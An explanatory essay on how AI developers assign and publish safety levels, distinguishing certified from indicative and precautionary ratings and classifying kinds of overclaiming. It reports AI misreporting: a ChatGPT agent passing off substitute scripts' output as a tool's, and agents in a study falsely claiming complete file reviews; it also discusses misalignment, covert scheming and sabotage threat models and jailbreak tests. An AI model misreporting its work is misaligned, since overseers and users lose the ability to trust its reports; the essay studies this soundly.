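# Overclaiming in AI safety assessments: certified and indicative assurance levels

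## Safety levels for AI and who assigns them

A safety level sums up in a word or two how dangerous an AI system is, or how well its developer has safeguarded it. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety levels for them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rates the risk of particular catastrophes with phrases such as "very low" and "low". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, records whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in fields such as biology and computer security.

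Most people who rely on a safety level will see only the rating, not the reasoning behind it. For Anthropic's August 2026 ratings, that reasoning takes up 186 pages, written by the company's own staff after they chose which dangers to look for and decided what the test results meant. A self-assigned level can still be correct, but it can easily be stronger than the evidence supports. To see where that might happen, readers need to know how a company decides on a level.

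### The levels in use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four threat models, meaning specific ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe.

| Threat model | What could go wrong | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, and so raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
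| Automated research and development | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or brings on other AI risks too quickly | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources use a model to obtain such weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-funded teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

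Three of these ratings had worsened by August. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats sabotage as part of misalignment in high-stakes settings (misalignment means, roughly, that a model works towards ends its developer would object to). The company now rated that risk "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk from automated research rose from "very low" in February to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic also revised its February verdict on non-novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The models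 behind the February rating had not changed, but Anthropic's knowledge of their safeguards had.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the point where a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the point where it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying a model at either level, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The levels apply to three "tracked" categories, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

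An earlier version of the framework also had Low and Medium grades, but a model below High now has no grade. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the two lower grades arguably made no practical difference, since everyone had agreed that a Medium model was fine to release, but its author misses them as a way of comparing models.

OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. The two ratings are therefore not on the same scale, and a single model could receive both without contradiction.

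News stories still use a third label, "ASL-3". Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The term at first referred to both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 it meant only a set of safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the older policy linked each capability level to the protections that would keep risk acceptable. Version 3, a complete rewrite in February 2026, linked them less closely.

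The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It instead sets out the kind of argument a developer should make, and it recommends the strictest standards for the whole industry because Anthropic cannot promise to follow them alone. The old labels remain as names for protections already in place. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran under ASL-3 protections, which include real-time filters, vetting of users exempt from them, and controls against theft of the model. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had only ASL-2 protections. "ASL-3" therefore now refers to a set of safeguards, and whether they are sufficient is a separate judgement.

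### From threat model to published level

To assign a safety level, a developer first chooses which threat models to consider, and a danger it leaves out gets no level. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish its criteria, but no outsider has to approve them. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as a separate category, while Anthropic does not include it among its four categories. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds the omission odd but grants that there is an argument for it, since a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself.

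Next the developer sets a threshold beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. Defining one can take detailed drafting. Anthropic, for example, will consider its threshold for automated research crossed in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that AI capabilities advance, or look set to advance, at double the rate expected without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

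Double progress means two normal years of progress in one year, and each year's gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, or 3 × 3 = 9 times overall. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a single year would have to bring about 81 times, not 18, to count as double progress. Doubling every researcher's output might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the pace of results.

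Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. In July it decided that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and admitted that this idea had been hard to define. The changes may well be improvements, but the company that has to stay under the threshold can also change it. thezvi argues that developers should face a much higher bar for making such changes when a model is already close to the threshold.

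Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits in advance to particular capability tests. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework gives no details of its tests, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test results also depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Testers can let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, or take many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so the same model can look weak or fairly capable depending on how many attempts the testers allow.

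In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked these two techniques. Anthropic itself also judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

Test results alone rarely settle a safety level. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic had warned in February that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

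What fills the gap is argument. For misalignment, the August report breaks the risk into three sources: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would show across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in narrow ones. For each of them, the risk is a product:

risk = (chance that the misalignment exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop)

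Anthropic then argues for its answers mostly in words. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", though it says safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to limit the damage if such misalignment did exist. As thezvi remarks, the formula is true by definition, so the result depends entirely on these claims, and they are not independent of one another. Anthropic concedes that if its models turned out to have strong covert capabilities (an ability to scheme without leaving traces that monitors can see), many of the other claims would fail too. Together, the claims pointed to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain.

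At Anthropic, subject experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and some trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the board. Those two bodies must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations.

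Developers publish the level in either a system card or a risk report. A system card comes out with each new model and describes what that model can do and how it behaves in tests. A risk report gives the developer's argument about the risks its models pose and its reasons for rating them as it does. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, covering its safeguards and some models it has never released. It decides what to black out in the public version.

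A safety level is hard to interpret without knowing what it applies to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case from November 2026, when Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

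### First, second and third parties

Auditors and standards bodies sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product. Reviews by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are first-party, however rigorous they are, because the group's members work for the company whose model they review. A second-party assessment is done by a customer, such as a hospital that tests a model before buying it, or by someone acting for a customer. A third-party assessment is done by a body independent of both the developer and its customers.

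Anthropic itself carries out most of the process described above. It must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. People and bodies within the company's own governance decide whether each condition is met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

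The policy sets fairly demanding terms for such a review when one takes place. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check on whether it followed its procedures. That check does not assess the substance, so a company could pass it with a safety level that is too favourable.

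Independent reviewers also differ in how much information they see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on quite different terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had a right to veto publication but did not use it. Two weeks later, METR had extensive non-public data for its review of another section.

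### How safe, and how good is the evidence?

Car safety ratings are a familiar comparison. A manufacturer can crash its own prototypes and announce that it expects the new model to earn five stars. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, crashes cars under a public protocol and awards the stars itself. The manufacturer may be right, and it probably knows the car better than anyone, but a buyer has more reason to believe five stars from Euro NCAP.

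One car might have four stars from testing, while another has five stars estimated by its maker. The second car has the higher rating but weaker evidence for it, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which car is safer. How safe someone says a product is and how good the evidence is for that claim are separate questions that need separate answers.

Assessments of AI also distinguish between how safe a system is and how well the evidence supports that judgement. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This left open whether the risk was in fact very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might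 already have crossed a warning threshold. AI Assurance Levels, a 2026 proposal, grades only how much confidence an audit can support and leaves the safety of the system to a separate judgement.

Developers' own levels often combine the size of a risk with how sure the developer is about it. Anthropic stated the two separately in its February verdict on novel weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". But someone who sees only that its August rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low" cannot tell how much of the change came from Anthropic finding more danger and how much from it becoming less sure.

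## Certified, indicative and precautionary levels

Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "High" are each company's judgement of its own models. Anyone deciding how far to rely on these judgements will want to know whether someone else has checked them, and what was checked. The AI field has no settled vocabulary for such checks. *AI assessments*, a policy paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, notes that policy texts sometimes use "assurance", "audits", "certification" and "verifications" interchangeably, and that some people stretch "audit" to cover investigative journalism.

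Neither "certified" nor "indicative" has an agreed meaning for AI safety levels either, so the definitions here are working ones. A level is certified if it meets five conditions:

1. Its criteria are public.
2. Someone independent of the claimant has examined the evidence, and not just a summary of it.
3. It names the system and version it covers, and the uses it extends to.
4. It lasts for a stated period, or for as long as stated conditions hold.
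5. A body other than the claimant can withdraw it.

A level that fails any one of these is indicative. It is a best estimate, and it may be a good one.

Anthropic's levels show why the conditions matter. Outsiders could see the July change to its automated-research threshold only because the threshold was public. Readers could reconcile its two November statements about that threshold only once they knew what each one covered. Anthropic revised its February rating for non-novel weapons itself, but no outside body could have withdrawn the rating if it hadn't.

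The August ratings meet some of the conditions. Their criteria are public, and a new report is due within three to six months. METR reviewed parts of the report, though not always with access to the underlying data. Only Anthropic can revise the ratings, so they are indicative, as are OpenAI's levels. The definition of a certified level is useful even though the leading developers all fail it, because readers can use it to identify which conditions are missing. A level that lacks only an expiry date is much better than one that no outsider has examined.

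### Declaration, certification, verification and validation

Standards bodies worked out most of the vocabulary for this kind of checking decades ago, at first for manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it in ISO/IEC 17000, which Slovenia's standards institute (SIST) adopted as *Conformity assessment* (2020). Its basic notion is attestation, which means issuing a statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. The statement is "certification" if a third party issues it and a "declaration" if the provider does, so Anthropic's "low" is a declaration.

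The standard defines "third party" fairly strictly. An assessment is still first-party if it is done by a consultant working on the developer's behalf and under its control, or by an investor in the product, which would seem to rule out a cloud company with a large stake in the developer. Whether an assessor free of the developer's control might still be biased by its fees is a separate problem. Regulators who act for consumers count as second parties because they represent the users' interest, so their approval would not be certification under ISO/IEC 17000. The working definition here is looser and requires independence only from the claimant, since a regulator that has seen the evidence seems as good a check as a private auditor.

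A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17029, covers bodies that check claims. Its text, which the Bahamas circulated for comment as BBSQ's *Conformity assessment* (2022), lists artificial intelligence among the possible new applications. The standard distinguishes verification from validation by the timing of what is claimed. Verification is a "confirmation of truthfulness" and applies to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. Validation is only a "confirmation of plausibility" and applies to an intended future use or a projected outcome.

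A safety level usually involves both sorts of claim. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider could verify those figures from the test logs. OpenAI also concludes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The logs cannot settle this, because it depends on what people will try to do with Astra over the coming months. An outsider could at most validate the conclusion by asking whether its assumptions are reasonable, for instance that real attackers will resemble the hired testers or that the filters will stay switched on.

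Claims about capability divide in a similar way. One successful demonstration proves that a model can break into a well-defended computer. But the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon covers every untried prompt, tool and user, which is why OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes evaluation results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An assessor can verify that testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability, but it is a projection to say that the ability is absent or that nobody will find it later. An assessor can therefore often verify a finding that a model is dangerous, but can mostly only validate a finding that it is safe.

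Verification and validation are not, strictly speaking, certification. ISO/IEC 17029 describes certification as an attestation of conformity "for a defined period", whereas a verification or validation statement reflects only the situation on the day of issue. *Conformity assessment* (2024), ISO's guide to running programmes under the standard, points out that the standard deals only with claims. A safety level is a claim about a model, so an outside body that confirmed "low risk" under this standard would be issuing a validation statement with no set duration.

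The working definition therefore treats the level as a claim that someone can check, as in validation, and requires a period of validity, as in certification. A certified "low risk" would mean that an independent body had found the developer's case plausible for that period. The body's rules would determine how sure it had to be, and can require "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, two grades that accountants also use.

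### Levels adopted as a precaution

Developers sometimes adopt a level without having shown that the model meets that level's definition. Two cases from 2025 established this practice.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Its policy at the time tied these to a capability threshold, which a model would cross if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks used as proxies for real weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

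Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It could rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections but not for ASL-3, and it wrote that it might go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the weaker protections were enough. It adopted ASL-3 partly to try out and debug the new protections before a model definitely required them.

Under the policy, uncertainty alone was enough to require the higher standard. Anthropic said in its announcement that a model needed this standard if it reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough before using the lower standard.

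Two months later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this, and its published results were mixed. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the agent on ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. In another SecureBio test, the agent could not get a biological design tool to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own. Seven experts OpenAI had invited to try dangerous tasks rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by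 months.

OpenAI was cautious partly because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that several increases could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor on its own. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor could miss the release that crosses the threshold.

 OpenAI used almost the same wording when OpenAI classified GPT-5's reasoning model.

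A precautionary level may reveal very little about what a developer believes. Suppose the harm from lacking extra protections when they are needed would be 50 times the burden of adopting them. Adopting them is then worthwhile once the chance that the model needs them exceeds 2 per cent. A developer that is 95 per cent sure a model falls below the threshold should still adopt the stricter level, although its best estimate, and so its indicative level, would be the lower one. Anthropic's announcement gave no probability for Opus 4, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was remote or even.

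Readers have misunderstood precautionary levels in both directions. Fortune (2025) described the newly launched ChatGPT agent as a product that could aid bioweapon development. "Could" might mean either that the agent had this ability or that nobody had ruled it out, and the OpenAI staff quoted in the article meant the second. By contrast, TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, when Anthropic had left the question open. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about how reaching ASL-3 differed from being treated as if it had.

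Further evidence can turn a precautionary level into an ordinary finding. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It had also gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. In its September announcement, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which in August it had only been unable to rule out.

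An outside body could also confirm a precautionary level. It would be confirming that the evidence left open whether a model had crossed the threshold, which is much easier than establishing that it had.

### Hard cases

An outsider who works only from public material is independent, but has often not seen the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, says that most third-party assessments of AI are of this kind and calls them "valuable but insufficient". Public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders cannot check some claims at all. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post by the writer of a website that analyses developers' safety claims, describes a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard as "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

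Such an outsider can still assess narrower claims. For example, anyone can send a fixed list of requests to a public chatbot and report how many it refused, and the outsider has all the evidence for that claim. But a level that also covers internal models or security against theft would remain indicative, however independent its author is.

The opposite case is a developer with excellent evidence and no outside check. OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra comes close. A working attack is about as direct as evidence of capability can be, and when OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen a public benchmark's problems in training, it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. But the level is indicative, because the people who weigh such evidence all answer to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations it receives, and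 a board committee oversees the decisions.

The Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led demonstrations that OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may have good grounds for extending the result to many systems, but that is a judgement, and an outside assessor who had no part in the decision could still test it.

A certificate can also meet all five conditions without covering the safety of the developer's model. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. An independent body can certify a developer against it, with a scope and an expiry date. The certificate covers how the developer manages AI, and a well-run developer can still build a dangerous model, but a customer may take the certificate to mean that the model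 is safe.

The mistake is easy to make because certification is "most often associated" with the management system standards ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environment), according to *What is certification?* (2021) by IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the European standards bodies, lists certification of management systems and certification of products as separate activities under separate standards, and favours the product standard for third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The term "registration" might help distinguish the two. IUPAC's *certification*, a glossary entry from the international chemistry union, records that people sometimes use that term for the certification of a management system.

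ACCA and EY sort AI assessments into those that examine governance, those that check conformity with rules, and those that measure performance. An assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 falls under governance and conformity. A safety level also requires evidence about performance, because the level depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

The last case is a certified model that someone has since fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. Even modest further training can matter a great deal. To test ChatGPT agent's full abilities, OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse the dangerous requests the public version refuses. A level that relied on the model's refusals would not be valid for that version. The certificate covers the version the assessor examined, so a fine-tuned model starts with no certified level of its own, though the old level may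 be a reasonable indication if the change was small.

Developers also change products without retraining the model, sometimes during an assessment. ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent had been carrying out long chains of searches and reasoning, but then began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on that part of the assessment fell below o3's. A low score from those days would have been a poor guide to the agent that users got.

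A model can also acquire new uses after release. In late September, OpenAI (2026) extended its system card for GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An assessor who had certified Astra as a chatbot would have to decide whether the assurance level still applied to these agents.

An expiry date is a weak defence against such changes, since a product can change the day after an assessor signs. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That would discipline careless auditors, but it would not withdraw a particular model's level, and a certified level needs someone who can do that.

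None of the five conditions specifies how much evidence the assessor must have seen. An independent body could meet all five by certifying that a named version of a model refused all 40 listed requests and setting the result to expire in six months. That certified level would rest on far weaker evidence than OpenAI's indicative level for Astra.

A sixth condition could set a minimum weight of evidence, which would stop developers from calling a level "certified" after a weak check. But the label would then combine independence and strength of evidence again. A reader who saw an indicative level could not tell whether it needed more testing because the evidence was poor, or an outside assessor because nobody independent had looked at it. Brundage and colleagues grade the strength of an audit separately, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out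 serious deception, which they consider infeasible for now. An independent assessment can rest on weak evidence, and strong evidence can come without independent assessment. Someone choosing between a certified level based on 40 refusals and an indicative level based on a working attack would do better to trust the indicative one.

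## What counts as overclaiming

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is stronger, broader, more precise or longer-lasting than the evidence supports. An independent body that certifies 40 refusals has thin evidence, but it overclaims only if it goes beyond reporting them, for example by calling the model safe. A developer can overclaim even about a safe model, because overclaiming depends on the gap between the claim and its evidence.

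### Lies, mistakes and hopes

Suppose a developer announces that its filter blocks 95 per cent of requests for help with malicious software. If the staff who wrote the announcement know the real figure is 80 per cent, they are lying. If they ran a large, realistic test, but a logging fault that nobody could reasonably have spotted counted some failures as blocks, they have made an honest error, because their evidence supported the figure. If they tested only requests in English and sincerely assumed that the filter works as well in other languages, they have overclaimed. The staff who lied have also overclaimed, but calling something an overclaim does not accuse anyone of lying.

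A developer that hopes to block 95 per cent by spring is being optimistic, and has claimed nothing about the filter as it is now. But wording a claim as a belief does not always make it harmless, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead people about its basis. Investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" will probably expect that the company asked a lawyer, and if it didn't, the sentence may mislead them even if it was sincere. People who read that a developer believes its model is low risk will likewise assume that someone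 tested it.

AI researchers also use "overclaiming" for false claims that AI agents make about their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent had skipped at least one file entirely. Just over half of the reports from those runs claimed a complete review, and another 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues count a statement as an overclaim only if the log contradicts it, and they make no assumption about intent. Safety levels need a wider definition, under which a claim is an overclaim if the evidence fails to support it, because nobody has a complete log of what a model could do.

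### Five kinds of overclaim

| Kind | What the evidence supports | The overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | We found no danger in two weeks of testing | There is no danger |
| Scope | Our public chatbot refuses requests for help with explosives | Our models refuse dangerous requests |
| Time | Testers rated the model low risk in March, two updates ago | The model is low risk |
| Precision | Five experts guessed at chances between 1 and 10 per cent | The chance is 4.2 per cent |
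| Source | An institute commented on our draft test plan | An institute reviewed our safety assessment |

A claim often becomes stronger when a writer moves from describing a result to judging it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as that a model is "safe enough". A score alone cannot establish that a model is safe enough, because someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. If researchers cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let them mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

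A claim based on an average can also be too strong. Suppose an old model scores 90 on nine safety tests and 50 on a tenth, while its successor scores 88 on the nine and 98 on the tenth. The average rises from 86 to 89, and the developer announces its safest model yet, although the new model does worse on nine of the ten tests. *Position* (Oh, 2026) reports similar problems with claims that a model is "state of the art". Across ten public benchmarks, more than half of the comparisons between top models lacked at least one property that the claim implies, such as a meaningfully large lead or a lead that holds across tasks.

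Even researchers with no model to sell often make claims broader than their evidence supports. Of the research papers coded for *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), 41 per cent made at least one such claim. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts in academic evaluations of language models state conclusions about "AI" as a category, although the researchers tested particular models. They stress that they are not alleging bad faith. Developers' arguments can have the same fault. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that one top-level claim was "materially broader" than the argument for it.

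Overclaims about time are hard to spot when a source gives no date, and Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4 per cent of the full papers they checked stated when the evaluation took place. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes such an overclaim about a well-known result from 2017, when researchers fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding text to the passages. The best system they studied scored 39 on the harder version of their test. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

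A precise figure is misleading when it implies work that nobody did. In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared a chief executive who says he believes the company has "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" with one who says he believes it has enough to meet demand. A reasonable person would assume that the first statement was based on a more detailed investigation. Similarly, a risk of "4.2 per cent" suggests a calculation, when the figure may be an average of guesses.

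A developer overclaims about source when it overstates who stands behind a conclusion, even if the conclusion itself is sound. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* requires a firm that writes "tests prove" or "doctors recommend" to have at least the level of support it claims, whether the advertisement states that support or only implies it. By that standard, a developer could print an institute's logo beside its rating only if the institute had endorsed the rating.

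### True of a part, misleading about the whole

Some overclaims of scope are hard to notice because every finding in the assessment is correct. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, in which an assessor examines one part, or a simplified version, and treats it as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A developer runs many models at once, including early versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but not examine an unreleased model that the developer's engineers use and that can change the company's code.

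Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. How a model behaves depends on its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can reach and the rules that send some requests to a different model. For example, an assessor might test a model behind a strict filter, and a month later the developer might loosen the filter because it was blocking chemistry students. The assessor's result would then be out of date. A result can also be wrong from the start if the assessor tested a trial set-up that never matched the public one.

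Safety is non-compositional, meaning that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A chatbot may refuse to plan a burglary, but someone could connect it to an agent that breaks the job into twenty errands that each seem harmless. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model inside them has worrying abilities. Testing only the bare model could therefore overstate the danger.

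Boundary mismatch is a security problem. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in poorly protected storage. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. An audit of the public service could be accurate and still miss the most serious weakness.

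Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole, though they admit that this is hard. An easier way to avoid overclaiming is for auditors to limit their conclusions to what they examined. A narrow conclusion may be enough for a customer choosing a chatbot, but a government worried about theft of the weights needs the wider assessment.

### What a summary may leave out

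A safety level can leave out detail without overclaiming. Any one-word summary of a long risk report, such as "low", leaves things out, so if that alone counted as overclaiming, every safety level would be an overclaim and the term would be useless.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, accepts that public documents have to compress information, and considers the compression accountable if readers can still follow the main steps from test to result, threshold, safeguards and remaining risk. Including everything can be just as unhelpful. The U.S. Supreme Court warned in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) that companies afraid of omitting anything might bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information".

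A better test is whether a reasonable reader would act differently on seeing the evidence. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) similarly treats a claim or omission in an advertisement as material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court set a somewhat lower bar for omissions. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely have considered it important in deciding how to vote, even if the vote would have stayed the same. For a safety level, the two tests will usually give the same result, because acting differently can simply mean asking for another safety evaluation before signing a contract.

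The reasonable-reader test permits many omissions. The *Omnicare* opinion gives the example of a company that calls a practice lawful after six senior lawyers approved it and one junior lawyer expressed doubts. The company need not mention those doubts, even if they later prove right. By the same reasoning, a developer could leave out that one of its seven reviewers wanted a worse rating, but not if that reviewer was the only biologist and the rating was for biological weapons. The files that agents skipped in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues were also worth disclosing, because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

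The reasonable reader varies with the audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and one aimed at children by how children would understand it. A rating in a press release therefore has to pass the test with customers and journalists, while one in a technical annex has to pass it only with specialists. These readers rarely see the evidence, so they can't easily apply the test themselves. The developer, or an assessor with enough access, usually has to judge what readers would have done.

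### Borderline claims

A developer's headline might read "Model rated low risk", with a note on page 140 that the rating excludes the version its own staff use. The headline is an overclaim if the exclusion would matter to its readers, and adding "for the public version" would fix it. The FTC would probably not consider the note enough, since it warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline when reasonable people may only glance at the headline. It judges the "net impression", a standard it repeated in the Federal Register (2016). The Supreme Court expects more of investors, who are supposed to read an opinion together with its hedges, but investors read formal filings, while most people learn of a safety level from a headline. Samadi notes that OpenAI described GPT-4o as only "marginally" crossing into medium risk for persuasion, and that the category may spread more easily than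 the qualification.

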